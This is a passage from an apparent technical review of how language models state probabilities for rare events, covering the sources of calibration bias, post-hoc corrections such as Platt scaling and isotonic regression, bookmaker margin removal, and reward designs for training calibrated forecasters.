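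One experiment suggests that a model's choices between gambles are connected to its judgments of risk. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used 3,000 choices between gambles to find a pattern in the activations of Gemma 2 9B that tracks which gambles it prefers. The model took more risks when they added this pattern to its activations and fewer when they subtracted it. The same intervention also changed the model's 1-to-7 ratings of the risk in real activities, such as cheating on an exam.

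But a risk rating can reflect how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is. Cheating on an exam may be risky because students often get caught or because the punishment is severe. The pattern also affected choices most in layer 39 of the network and ratings most in layer 8, so the two effects may not share a cause. Zhu and colleagues could test the connection more directly by asking the altered model for the chance of getting caught.

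### Evidence on where biases come from

A few studies have compared stages of training, but none covered forecasts of rare events. In the lottery study, Ge and colleagues compared open models that share a family or a base model but differ in later training. Versions trained for mathematical reasoning came much closer to maximizing payoff than conversational versions. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think start from the same base model, so post-training must explain the difference. Later rounds of training on preferences and checked answers had no consistent effect, so Ge and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the first round, in which a model imitates example answers.

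Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, conclude instead that cognitive biases in general depend more on the base model than on the instruction data used to finetune it. They took two older base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained one version of each on its own set of example instructions and answers and another version on the other model's set. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two shared datasets showed the same pattern.

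This is good evidence that pretraining has a large effect on how these models' biases differ, but weaker evidence that the biases came from people. If both base models had picked up a human bias equally strongly, comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The two models also differ in design, not just in training text.

The bias closest to probability weighting is the *certainty effect*, an excessive preference for sure outcomes over gambles. On a scale from −1 to 1, T5's original post-training strengthened this bias from 0.09 to 0.17. OLMo's score fell from 0.00 to −0.13 after its original post-training, indicating a bias in the opposite direction.

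Finding a distortion in a base model, before any post-training, may not be enough to trace it to human judgment. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose small amounts of money. People rate gains and losses about equally strongly in this task, but most of the models rated gains more strongly. So did a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which on average rated winning £5 at about +41 and losing £5 at about −32. Marks and Vollberg call this base-model result preliminary. If it holds, pretraining can produce a consistent bias that people don't show in the same task.

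In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) made the most direct attempt to trace stated confidence to particular documents. They used open models with public training data. After a model answered a question and stated its confidence, they searched its training data for ten documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the number the model gave. They then estimated each document's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in the same direction as training on the exchange itself.

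If a model bases its confidence on what it has read about the subject, documents about the subject should influence that confidence more than other documents do. They did in 59% of comparisons for OLMo2-7B, but in only 44% for the larger OLMo2-13B. For the question "What genre is Foxy Brown?", some of the most influential documents for another model, OLMo-7B, had little in common with the question except words such as "confidence". Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

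That fits the copying route, but the method can't show why a model wrote 0.9 and not 0.6. When the researchers removed the stated confidence from the exchange and repeated the analysis, the results barely changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the method measures influence on the exchange as a whole.

### Tests that would separate the routes

The first test is to ask a base model and its post-trained version to forecast the same events, then fit the recalibration slope at each end of the probability scale. OpenAI compared the two versions of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, and Merrill and colleagues compared those of Llama 3.1 on forecasts of fast-growing quantities. Post-training made the errors worse in both cases, but neither comparison measured stated probabilities for rare events. The test should put each question to the base model in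 several kinds of document, such as a market page, a news article and a table of past forecasts, because the model's answer may depend on who seems to be writing.

A base model can also help researchers distinguish copying how people write forecasts from learning how often events happen. Researchers could have it continue a news story about a bill 1,000 times and count the continuations in which the bill passes. If the bill passes in 2% of them but the model writes 5% when a document calls for a forecast, the extra three points probably come from how people write forecasts. If it passes in 5% of them, the model may have learned the wrong frequency from its training text. The count is an imperfect measure because journalists write more about bills that pass.

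A cleaner experiment would add the distortion to the training text deliberately. Researchers could invent a type of pump and write thousands of maintenance reports about it, along with notes in which engineers estimate the chance that a pump fails within a year. They would make four versions of this text, one for each combination of the actual failure rate (2% or 5%) and the engineers' estimate (2% or 5%). They would then train a copy of the same base model on each version and ask each copy for the chance that a new pump fails within a year.

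If the model's answers match the engineers' numbers, it is copying them. If they match the actual failures, it is learning from outcomes. If they fall in between, the experiment measures how much copying and learning from outcomes each contribute. Giving all four copies of the model the same post-training would show whether post-training removes a copied error. Asking about other machines would show whether the error spreads beyond the subject the model learned it from. The method is practical, since Zhang and Stadie have already trained two copies of a model on documents that differed only in whether they revealed outcomes. But nobody seems to have used it to train a model on deliberately distorted probabilities.

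The third test relies on differences in human error between subjects. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the favorite-longshot bias in politics but not in sports. A model that copied such prices should show the same difference, while a general habit of hedging should affect its forecasts in both.

A modest number of questions could be enough to detect the difference. Le's slopes for Kalshi prices between two days and a week before closing were 1.83 for politics and 1.04 for sports. If a model copied those prices and *a* is zero, political events that it put at 10% would happen 1.8% of the time, and sports events 9.2% of the time. By the sample-size formula for calibration tests, about 72 independent political questions at 10% would be enough to tell a rate of 1.8% from 10%. The same number of sports questions would show whether the error is equally large there.

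A model could match the human pattern on both politics and sports for another reason, such as politics being harder for people and models alike to predict. Adding weather would make the test stricter because Qiu and Qiu found a different pattern there, with favorites overpriced late in trading but most cheaper contracts priced about right. If a model's probabilities were too moderate for politics, well calibrated for sports, and too high only for the likeliest temperatures, a general habit could hardly explain the combination. A mismatch on weather would be weaker evidence, because the model may have read very few weather prices.

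The closest experiment so far concerns attitudes to risk. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) gave five models choices between a safe option and gambles with the same average payoff, set in different stories. When a sports team was losing, the models took the biggest gamble 86% of the time, compared with 1% when the score was level. The pattern reversed in a story about changing careers, and there was hardly any difference in one about a business merger. When Payne gave two of the models the same kind of choice in purely mathematical form, the effect of gains and losses disappeared.

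Payne concludes that the models pick up biases from the language of each subject. The results fit that explanation, but gambling when far behind is often good tactics in sport, so some of the difference may not be a bias. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people's choices would have changed between stories in the same way.

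## Correcting stated probabilities after the fact

If events that a model puts at 5% happen 2% of the time, a user can replace each new 5% with 2%. This correction is the same whether the model estimated the chances badly, hedged a sound estimate or copied human forecasters. It requires only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, so it works without access to the model's internals.

A correction is based on one model's record with one prompt and one mix of questions, so it may not work if any of these changes. For example, a model might give a 5% chance to events that happen 2% of the time because post-training taught it to hedge. If its developer then changes the training, the new version's 5% forecasts may be accurate, and the old correction would make them worse. A correction also changes only the number people see, so it doesn't affect any decisions the model makes itself.

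### Three ways to fit a correction

*Platt scaling* uses the recalibration line as a formula for new forecasts:

log odds of corrected probability = a + b × log odds of stated probability

The fitted *a* and *b* are the values that give the lowest average log penalty on past forecasts. A slope *b* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which is called *extremizing*. The intercept *a* raises or lowers all of them. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1.32, 5% becomes 2% and 95% becomes 98%.

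Platt scaling assumes that the error follows one straight line in log odds across the whole scale. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), this holds if the scores of events that happen and the scores of those that don't form two bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, plentiful forecasts in the middle can make up for scarce ones in the tails. Suppose a calibrated forecaster makes 2,000 independent forecasts, half at 20% and half at 80%. The fitted slope will usually be within 0.08 of the correct value, 1. If half are at 1% and half at 5%, the slope could easily be off by 0.4, so it can't reliably distinguish this forecaster from one who needs a slope of 1.32. When a set includes both middle and tail forecasts, the middle therefore largely determines the slope, and the formula applies that slope to the tails even if they need a different one.

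*Isotonic regression* assumes only that events with higher stated probabilities are at least as likely to happen, not that the correction follows a straight line. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) points out that the method therefore can't repair forecasts that rank events wrongly. Suppose 3 of 100 events given a 1% chance happened, along with 1 of 100 given 2% and 5 of 100 given 4%. The 1% events happened more often than the 2% events, so the method pools those two groups. Four of the 200 pooled events happened, so forecasts of 1% and 2% both become 2%. Forecasts of 4% become 5%.

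Isotonic regression sets each step using only nearby forecasts, so it needs hundreds or thousands of forecasts in each tail. If none of the 100 lowest forecasts had come true, it would correct them all to 0%, although events that each had a 3% chance of happening would have about a 5% chance of producing the same result. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026), a study of weekly stock-market forecasts, avoids corrections to 0% or 100% by keeping the corrected probabilities between 1% and 99%.

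*Beta calibration* fits a separate slope for each end. For a stated probability p, the formula is

log odds of corrected probability = a + L × ln p − H × ln(1 − p)

L acts as the slope near 0%, where ln(1 − p) is almost zero, and H acts as the slope near 100%. If L and H are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes. In the earlier example, the model's 2% events happen 4% of the time, its 50% events happen half the time, and its 98% events happen 99% of the time. Platt scaling fits a slope of 0.94 and hardly changes the probabilities at either end. Beta calibration matches all three rates, with L at 0.72 and H at 1.28.

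Because beta calibration fits a separate slope for each end of the probability scale, each slope depends mostly on forecasts from its own end, where data are scarce. The switch from one slope to the other always comes at 50%, according to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022). Beta calibration would therefore fit poorly if a model's errors began only below 5%.

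### What a fixed multiplier does to a 5% forecast

Some systems skip the fitting and use a multiplier from earlier work. Multiplying log odds by √3 turns a stated 5% into 0.6%. Whether that helps depends on the true rate. The table shows how much each forecast adds to the expected penalty, compared with stating the true rate.

| True rate | Brier, stating 5% | Brier, stating 0.6% | Log score, stating 5% | Log score, stating 0.6% |
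|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 2.5% | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

The correction improves both the Brier score and the log score when the true rate is 2%. At 3% it worsens both, and the excess log penalty rises about fivefold. In between, it improves the Brier score but not the log score. Telling a true rate of 2% from one of 3% takes about 2,000 independent forecasts, so most developers who apply the multiplier can't know which case applies to them.

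The multiplier can improve a model's overall score while making its forecasts of rare events much worse. Suppose half of a model's forecasts are 30%, for events that happen 19% of the time, and half are 5%, for events that happen 3% of the time. The multiplier corrects the first group almost perfectly, lowering its log penalty by 0.031, but raises the second group's by 0.019, so the overall score still improves. That doesn't always happen. The same multiplier, √3, improved the AIA Forecaster's averages of o3 runs but worsened the single GPT-5.1 forecasts that Yuan and colleagues tested.

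### Corrections by source and in time order

Fitting a separate correction to each subject can remove a lot of error. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling for each model and field lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without special training, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three models already trained on the task. This method needs outcomes from every field, and dividing the forecasts by subject leaves few in each group. Recent systems therefore share some of the correction across subjects.

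Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting system that searches the web, and tested it on 400 questions from ForecastBench, which draws on nine sources. One of its corrections is Platt scaling with a slope and intercept shared across sources, plus a separate offset for each source that raises or lowers all of that source's forecasts. A penalty on large offsets keeps the correction for sources with few questions close to the shared one.

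Murphy reports results on a "Brier index", which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). A rise from 70 to 71 means the Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.084. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 0.72 points when the model was given crowd forecasts and by 1.48 when it wasn't. With source offsets, the gains were 0.98 and 1.80. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear gain.

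In the main calibration tests, Murphy corrected each forecast with a formula fitted to all the others, which could include forecasts of the same question for other dates. Murphy acknowledges that this may make the results look better than they should. Murphy also describes overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on questions from DBnomics, a data service. The offsets don't quite suit these errors, which call for a different slope for each source. An offset can substitute for a slope only if most of a source's forecasts are on the same side of 50%. Because the system kept its submitted forecasts between 2% and 98%, the tests provide little evidence about more extreme probabilities.

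In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) replayed 4,974 resolved questions in order, fitting each correction only to questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the forecast. They left forecasts uncorrected until 150 outcomes had accumulated. For forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, isotonic regression, the more flexible method, scored 0.07556, barely better than Platt scaling at 0.07573.

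They then combined these outside forecasts with those of four language models, using different weights for each source of questions. For a source with n resolved questions, its own weights counted for n/(n + 50) of the total, and the weights for all sources together made up the rest. A source's own weights therefore counted for half with 50 resolved questions and 80% with 200. This lowered the Brier score to 0.07319, from 0.07428 with one set of weights for all sources. The rule was used here to set weights for combining forecasts, but it could also share calibration slopes between subjects. The full system beat the corrected outside forecasts by 3.35%. On 1,173 later questions the gain was similar, but its interval included zero.

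When even fewer outcomes are available, a long-run frequency can help. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* shifts the log odds of every forecast from Jev, the commercial model that answers only in probabilities, so that the average forecast matches a frequency drawn mostly from 35 years of stock-index history. If the average forecast were 5% and the long-run rate 2%, the method would subtract 0.95 from each forecast's log odds, turning a 10% forecast into 4%. The shift could be used after four forecasts, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression could be used only after 26 outcomes. It corrects forecasts that are too high across the whole range, but it does not correct compression.

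### A correction that reads the question

All these methods apply the same correction to any two forecasts of 5% from the same source. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator (BBC) can correct them differently because it also reads the question. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to take a question and another model's forecast and produce a range of plausible probabilities. The mean of that range is the corrected forecast.

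BBC was trained on the outcomes and human forecasts of 7,824 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved before April 2025. The standard corrections were fitted to questions that resolved between April and July, and all the methods were tested on 1,614 questions that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. BBC had the best Brier score for all seven models, beating the better standard correction by 0.003 to 0.007. It had the lowest calibration error for five of the seven.

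They also applied the corrections, without refitting, to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table gives the average calibration error for two open models.

| Correction | Qwen3-32B, original sites | Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | Qwen3-8B, original sites | Qwen3-8B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.152 |
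| BBC | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.061 |

On Kalshi questions, both standard corrections did worse than no correction, probably because 83% of the original test questions resolved "no". A correction fitted to similar questions lowers probabilities, which makes forecasts worse where "yes" is more common.

The same imbalance accounts for much of the improvement on the original sites. With hindsight, a forecaster who gave the base rate of 17% for every test question would have had a Brier score of 0.141. Platt scaling improved Qwen3-32B's score from 0.158 to 0.142, which only brought it level with that forecaster. BBC reached 0.133 for Qwen3-32B and 0.125 for Claude Sonnet 4, which requires some ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones.

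The comparison also puts Platt scaling at a disadvantage, because Dai and colleagues applied it to the probability itself instead of its log odds. On that scale, 1% and 5% are almost the same number. Platt scaling would have to multiply the probabilities by about 41 to keep these two as far apart as they are in log odds, and if 5% stayed at 5%, that multiplier would turn 50% into near-certainty. The isotonic results don't have this problem. None of the results cover the tails separately.

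In one experiment, they moved every human forecast in the training data halfway to 50%, so that 2% became 26%, and retrained BBC. For Claude Sonnet 4, the corrected forecasts' Brier score rose from 0.126 to 0.157 and their calibration error from 0.036 to 0.174. Both were worse than the scores for Claude's uncorrected forecasts (0.146 and 0.104), even though the training still included the true outcomes. Real prices are less distorted. A market with a slope of 1.83, like Le's figure for some political contracts on Kalshi, would price a 2% event at about 11 cents. But the experiment shows that a correction trained on human forecasts compressed toward 50% can pass that compression on to the model's forecasts.

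### Turning prices into probabilities

Developers also show market prices to models as evidence. Tiwari and colleagues found that a model's forecast added about half as much to an outside forecast if the model had seen that forecast first. Developers can avoid this by asking the model first and combining the numbers afterwards, though the price may need correcting with either method.

Suppose a bookmaker's odds on the three possible results of a football match return $1.25, $5 and $20 per dollar bet, including the stake. Dividing 1 by each gives 80%, 20% and 5%, which add up to 105%. The extra 5% is the bookmaker's margin, and there are several ways to remove it. In what follows, r is any one of these raw numbers and B is their total, 1.05.

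- *Basic normalization* divides each r by B. It shrinks every number by the same proportion, so it leaves any favorite-longshot bias in place.
- The *power method* uses r^k, with k chosen so that the results add up to 100%. Here k is 1.082. Raising numbers below 1 to a power above 1 shrinks the small ones proportionally more.
- *Shin's method* assumes that the bookmaker is protecting itself against insiders who place a share z of the bets. The probability is [√(z² + 4(1 − z)r²/B) − z] / (2(1 − z)), with z again chosen so that the total is 100%. Here z is 2.7%.

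| Outcome | Raw | Basic | Power | Shin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 80% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 77.8% |
| Draw | 20% | 19.0% | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| Away win | 5% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

The choice of method matters most for long shots. It makes little difference for the favorite in an example from a software guide hosted by the R Project. With odds of 4.20, 3.70 and 1.95, the three methods put the favorite's probability at 50.2%, 50.6% and 50.5%.

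Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers'odds in modelling football scores*, cite several comparisons in which Shin's method beat basic normalization. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, object to both Shin's method and the power method after studying 90,014 football matches and five bookmakers. The power method uses only a power, with no separate scaling factor, but fitting the matches required a factor below 1. They argue that under Shin's theory, a small margin should mean few insiders and therefore less accurate odds, but they found no such relationship. This objection is weak because in Shin's theory the bookmaker sets the odds before the insiders bet, so insiders needn't make the odds more accurate. When past results are available, Goto and colleagues fit one power to them and rescale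 the total to 100%. This beat two older regression methods for all five bookmakers.

Shin's method and the power method both infer the bias from the margin. If the prices of "yes" and "no" on an exchange add up to exactly $1, there is no margin, and both methods leave the prices unchanged. A 20-cent political contract on Kalshi would stay at 20%, while Le's slope of 1.83, with *a* at zero, implies a probability of about 7%. Prediction-market prices therefore need a correction fitted to outcomes.

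### Why the cause of the bias still matters

A correction fitted to past outcomes requires a theory of the bias only when it is applied to prices that arise differently from those it was fitted to. In Snowberg and Wolfers' racing data, a correction fitted to bets on single horses would turn odds of 39/1 into a chance of 1 in 54. If bettors' love of risk were the only cause of the bias, that would also be right for an exacta, a bet on which horses will finish first and second, in order. If bettors instead misjudge both the first horse's chance of winning and the second horse's chance of following it, the exacta's true chance is about 1 in 40, as the odds imply, and the correction adds an error.

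Other theories imply that the correction should differ between markets. In Manski's account, long shots cost too much because traders disagree, so the correction should shrink as their beliefs converge. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's account, the correction can change direction, because favorites are too cheap when bettors' private tips are good and too expensive when the tips are poor. A single slope fitted to both kinds of race could be wrong for each kind even if it is right on average.

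### Rules for use

1. Fit the correction on earlier events and test it on later ones. Keep all forecasts of the same event on one side of the split.
2. Fit it to the kind of forecast it will correct, with the same prompt, subjects and number of averaged runs.
3. Refit for each model version. Keep the uncorrected numbers, so that a new version's forecasts can show whether the old correction still beats no correction.
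4. Report the tails separately. For forecasts below 5% and above 95%, give the number of events expected before and after the correction, and the number that happened.
5. Don't let the correction produce probabilities more extreme than the data support. If none of n independent, similar events happened, the true rate could still be about 3/n. A hundred such events can't justify a forecast below 3%, and a forecast of 0.5% needs about 600. A long-run frequency from another source can justify going lower.

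## Correcting through questions and training

A fitted correction rescales a model's forecasts without changing the model. Changing the question or the training can improve the forecasts directly, but the right change depends on the cause of the error. If the model estimates probabilities well but reports them too cautiously, it needs an incentive to report its actual estimates. Poor estimates call for better information, a better way to combine it, or training on actual outcomes.

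### Asking for a bolder number

Alur and colleagues report that models often give even certain outcomes a probability of 95%, on the grounds that "unexpected things might happen". Users can counter this by asking for the estimate and the safety margin as separate numbers, then ignoring the margin. They can also tell the model that its answer will be graded with a log score, which penalizes caution about rare events.

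The prompt also has to let the model give small numbers. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) asked a model for a percentage between 1 and 99, so it couldn't state a chance of 0.2%. Allowing decimals and lower values would fix this, and so would asking for a chance of "1 in N". Models favor round numbers, but neighboring round values of N, such as 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, are at most 2.5 times apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes the chance by a factor of about 1.6 at most. For a very likely event, the question should ask for the chance that it doesn't happen.

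Experiments with rewording prompts are not very encouraging. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better forecasting prompts, but performance barely changed. Alur and colleagues, however, cite earlier research as evidence that prompts matter a great deal. Both claims are about forecasting performance in general, so neither settles whether a prompt can make an overly cautious model lower its forecast from 5% to an accurate 2%.

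Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared the effect of a prompt with the effect of training. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One copy earned a reward only for correct answers, while the other's reward also scored its stated confidence. They then tested each copy with and without an instruction to analyze its own uncertainty. These are the average calibration errors:

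| Reward in training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Correct answers and confidence | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The instruction helped both copies, but the reward made a much larger difference. The error here was the model's overconfidence in its own answers, and a prompt might do more to correct excessive caution.

### Supplying a base rate and separating the evidence

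A bolder prompt can't repair a wrong estimate. The model may have ignored how often such events happen, or it may have combined its evidence badly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, address both problems by doing the final calculation outside the model. Their method starts from a fixed set of search results:

1. It sets a base rate, using historical data where they exist. Otherwise it usually asks the model for one before showing it any evidence.
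2. It shows the model one piece of evidence at a time and asks what that piece implies about the outcome. For questions with a list of possible answers, the model replies with verbal labels for the strength of support, and gives no forecast.
3. It groups pieces that share a source and keeps one from each group.
4. A program turns the replies into likelihoods and combines them with the base rate by Bayes' rule.

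Suppose an event has a base rate of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and a news report is three times as likely to appear when the event is going to happen as when it isn't. The report raises the odds to 3 to 49, or a 5.8% chance. A second, independent report of the same strength raises the chance to 15.5%. If both reports repeat the same press release, the chance stays at 5.8%, and counting them as separate evidence would nearly triple it.

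With the same evidence, LEAP improved accuracy for all five models that Chen and colleagues tested, and the Brier score for three of them. They examined a subset of tasks more closely:

| Method | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads everything and forecasts | 0.184 | 0.269 |
| The same, with the base rate supplied | 0.151 | 0.251 |
| LEAP without a base rate | 0.213 | 0.281 |
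| LEAP without grouping shared sources | 0.158 | 0.230 |
| Full LEAP | 0.088 | 0.206 |

Supplying the base rate helped even when the model made the forecast itself. Separating the evidence without supplying a base rate gave worse results than doing nothing. The full method used about twice as many tokens as a direct forecast.

LEAP's gains came from making overconfident forecasts more moderate, so they don't show that it would help a model that is already too moderate. The calibration error measures confidence in the option the model rates most likely, on a benchmark that mixes forecasting with looking up facts, so it doesn't show how LEAP handles an event with a 1% chance.

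Alur and colleagues' results also favor doing the arithmetic outside the model. When they had a model read ten forecasts and write a final one, its Brier score was 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 from a plain average. The model beat the average only when it could run new searches to settle disagreements between the forecasts, which brought its score to 0.1125.

Splitting an event into stages carries a different risk, because multiplying the model's probabilities for the stages also multiplies any errors in them. Splitting corrects the estimate only if the model judges the stages better than the whole event.

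### What a score rewards near 0% and 100%

Training on outcomes can change a model's estimate as well as the number it reports. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many forecasts, each is scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Every proper scoring rule favors the honest number, but the Brier score does so only weakly for rare events. Saying 3% when the true chance is 1% adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty, the same as saying 52% when the true chance is 50%, so a Brier reward gives no more incentive to correct the first error than the second. The log score adds about 0.009 for the first error and 0.0008 for the second, so a log reward gives more than eleven times as much incentive to correct the first.

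The log score doesn't make rare events more informative, though. Out of 100 events with a 1% chance, about 99 don't happen, and each of those slightly favors a forecast of 1% over one of 3%. The one that happens strongly favors 3%. Under either scoring rule, it takes several hundred such events to distinguish the 1% forecast's advantage from luck.

Log rewards can also make training unstable, because a single confident but wrong forecast can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.1%, the log penalty is 6.9 points, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

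Developers often limit the log penalty for this reason, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet* that a log score with a floor on the probability is no longer exactly proper. Suppose the scoring program treats any probability below 1% as 1%. For an event with a 2% chance, an honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.098, while a forecast of 0% has an average penalty of 0.092. In general, 0% is the best forecast for any event less likely than about 2.7 times the floor. A lower floor affects fewer events but allows larger penalties.

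### A training shortcut that favors extremes

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average reward. The standard version also divides the difference between each answer's reward and that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With forecasts, this division can cancel the incentive to be honest.

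Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group are 10% and half are 1%. The table shows how much higher the 1% forecasts score than the 10% forecasts under a log reward.

| | Event doesn't happen (90% of the time) | Event happens (10% of the time) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the division | +0.095 | −2.303 | −0.144 |
| After the division | +2 | −2 | +1.6 |

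Before the division, the occasional surprise penalizes the 1% forecasts so heavily that honest forecasts score better overall. The division makes a surprise count no more than an ordinary result, so training reinforces the overly extreme forecast.

Bereket and Leskovec showed this in a simulation with 20 kinds of events. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to 1%, the lowest value allowed, for every kind of event with a chance below 50%, and to 99% for every kind above it. Removing the division cut the calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, the same change cut the error from 0.292 to 0.036. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions barely changed in either case, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

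Ye and colleagues also found that the division made forecasts too extreme on questions with several possible outcomes, but they prove that it can flatten forecasts under other conditions. If a model trained on outcomes is badly calibrated, its developer should therefore check the training algorithm before attributing the errors to human text.

### Rewarding confidence as well as correct answers

A reward for correct answers alone doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it doesn't keep that confidence accurate. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the copy of the model trained with this reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had always claimed 100% confidence. The reward also doesn't stop training from pushing token probabilities toward certainty, because, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proves, a model can get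 the highest reward by putting all its probability on a single correct answer.

Damani and colleagues' remedy is *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). A model that states confidence q receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

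The log score would not work here. A model that gave its best answer, with a 50% chance of being right, and stated 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The wrong answer would score higher on average whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. This problem doesn't arise when a model forecasts an outside event, because it can't affect the outcome.

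RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On six datasets that the training didn't cover, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.40 before either kind of training. Damani and colleagues don't report separate results near 0% and 100%, where the Brier term gives the weakest incentive.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that a combined reward like RLCR's sets accuracy against calibration. If a model is overconfident and its confident answers are more often right, then training that makes confident answers rarer also makes right answers rarer. The paper's method, DCPO, applies one reward to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and another to the tokens that state the confidence. These are averages for Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks:

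| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO did best on both measures, but the evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy is weak. On three of the five benchmarks, RLCR was more accurate than correctness-only training when both models had to state their confidence. It was less accurate on the other two, which are competition sets with only 30 problems each.

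The paper also reports that RLCR's stated confidence collapsed toward extreme values, while DCPO's was spread more evenly. However, DCPO's reward favors stating 0% or 100% when the true chance of being right is close to either. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which combines whether this answer was right with the share of the group's eight answers that were right. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, all eight are wrong 66% of the time, which makes the target 0, so stating 0% gives the smallest average penalty. The same is true for any chance below about 8%, and for any chance above about 92%, stating 100% gives the smallest average penalty. The paper's proof of calibration assumes a strictly proper score, which this reward is not, though squaring the difference would fix this.

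### Training on outcomes or on prices

For forecasts of outside events, the outcome itself can supply the reward. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts on about four dates for each. The model searched for news, read it and gave a probability for each possible outcome. Its Brier score on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores add up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so they are higher than the usual ones.)

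They then separated two sources of error. An *information gap* arises when the model fails to find useful evidence, and a *reporting gap* arises when its number doesn't match what the evidence supports. When both models used the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Giving the untrained model the articles the trained one had found improved its score by only 0.016. Training therefore improved the use of evidence more than the search for it. The reporting gap includes both misjudgment and caution, so the experiment can't show which one training reduced.

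Other results are mixed. On 1,265 Polymarket questions, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.067 for the best of its models trained on 10,000 questions, compared with 0.043 for the market's prices. Its most effective version, an ensemble, did better but was still less accurate than the market. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues used a Brier reward on more than 2,100 resolved questions and improved calibration by 30–40%. Their model scored 0.254, ahead of four leading models, but on the usual Brier scale, where lower is better, answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The Eternis forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues probed was also trained with reinforcement learning and was still overconfident.

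Correction is difficult partly because a single outcome reveals little about an event's probability. If the event happens, a model that correctly gave it a 10% chance looks worse than one that gave it 60%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewards based on one outcome can also teach a model to rationalize that outcome.

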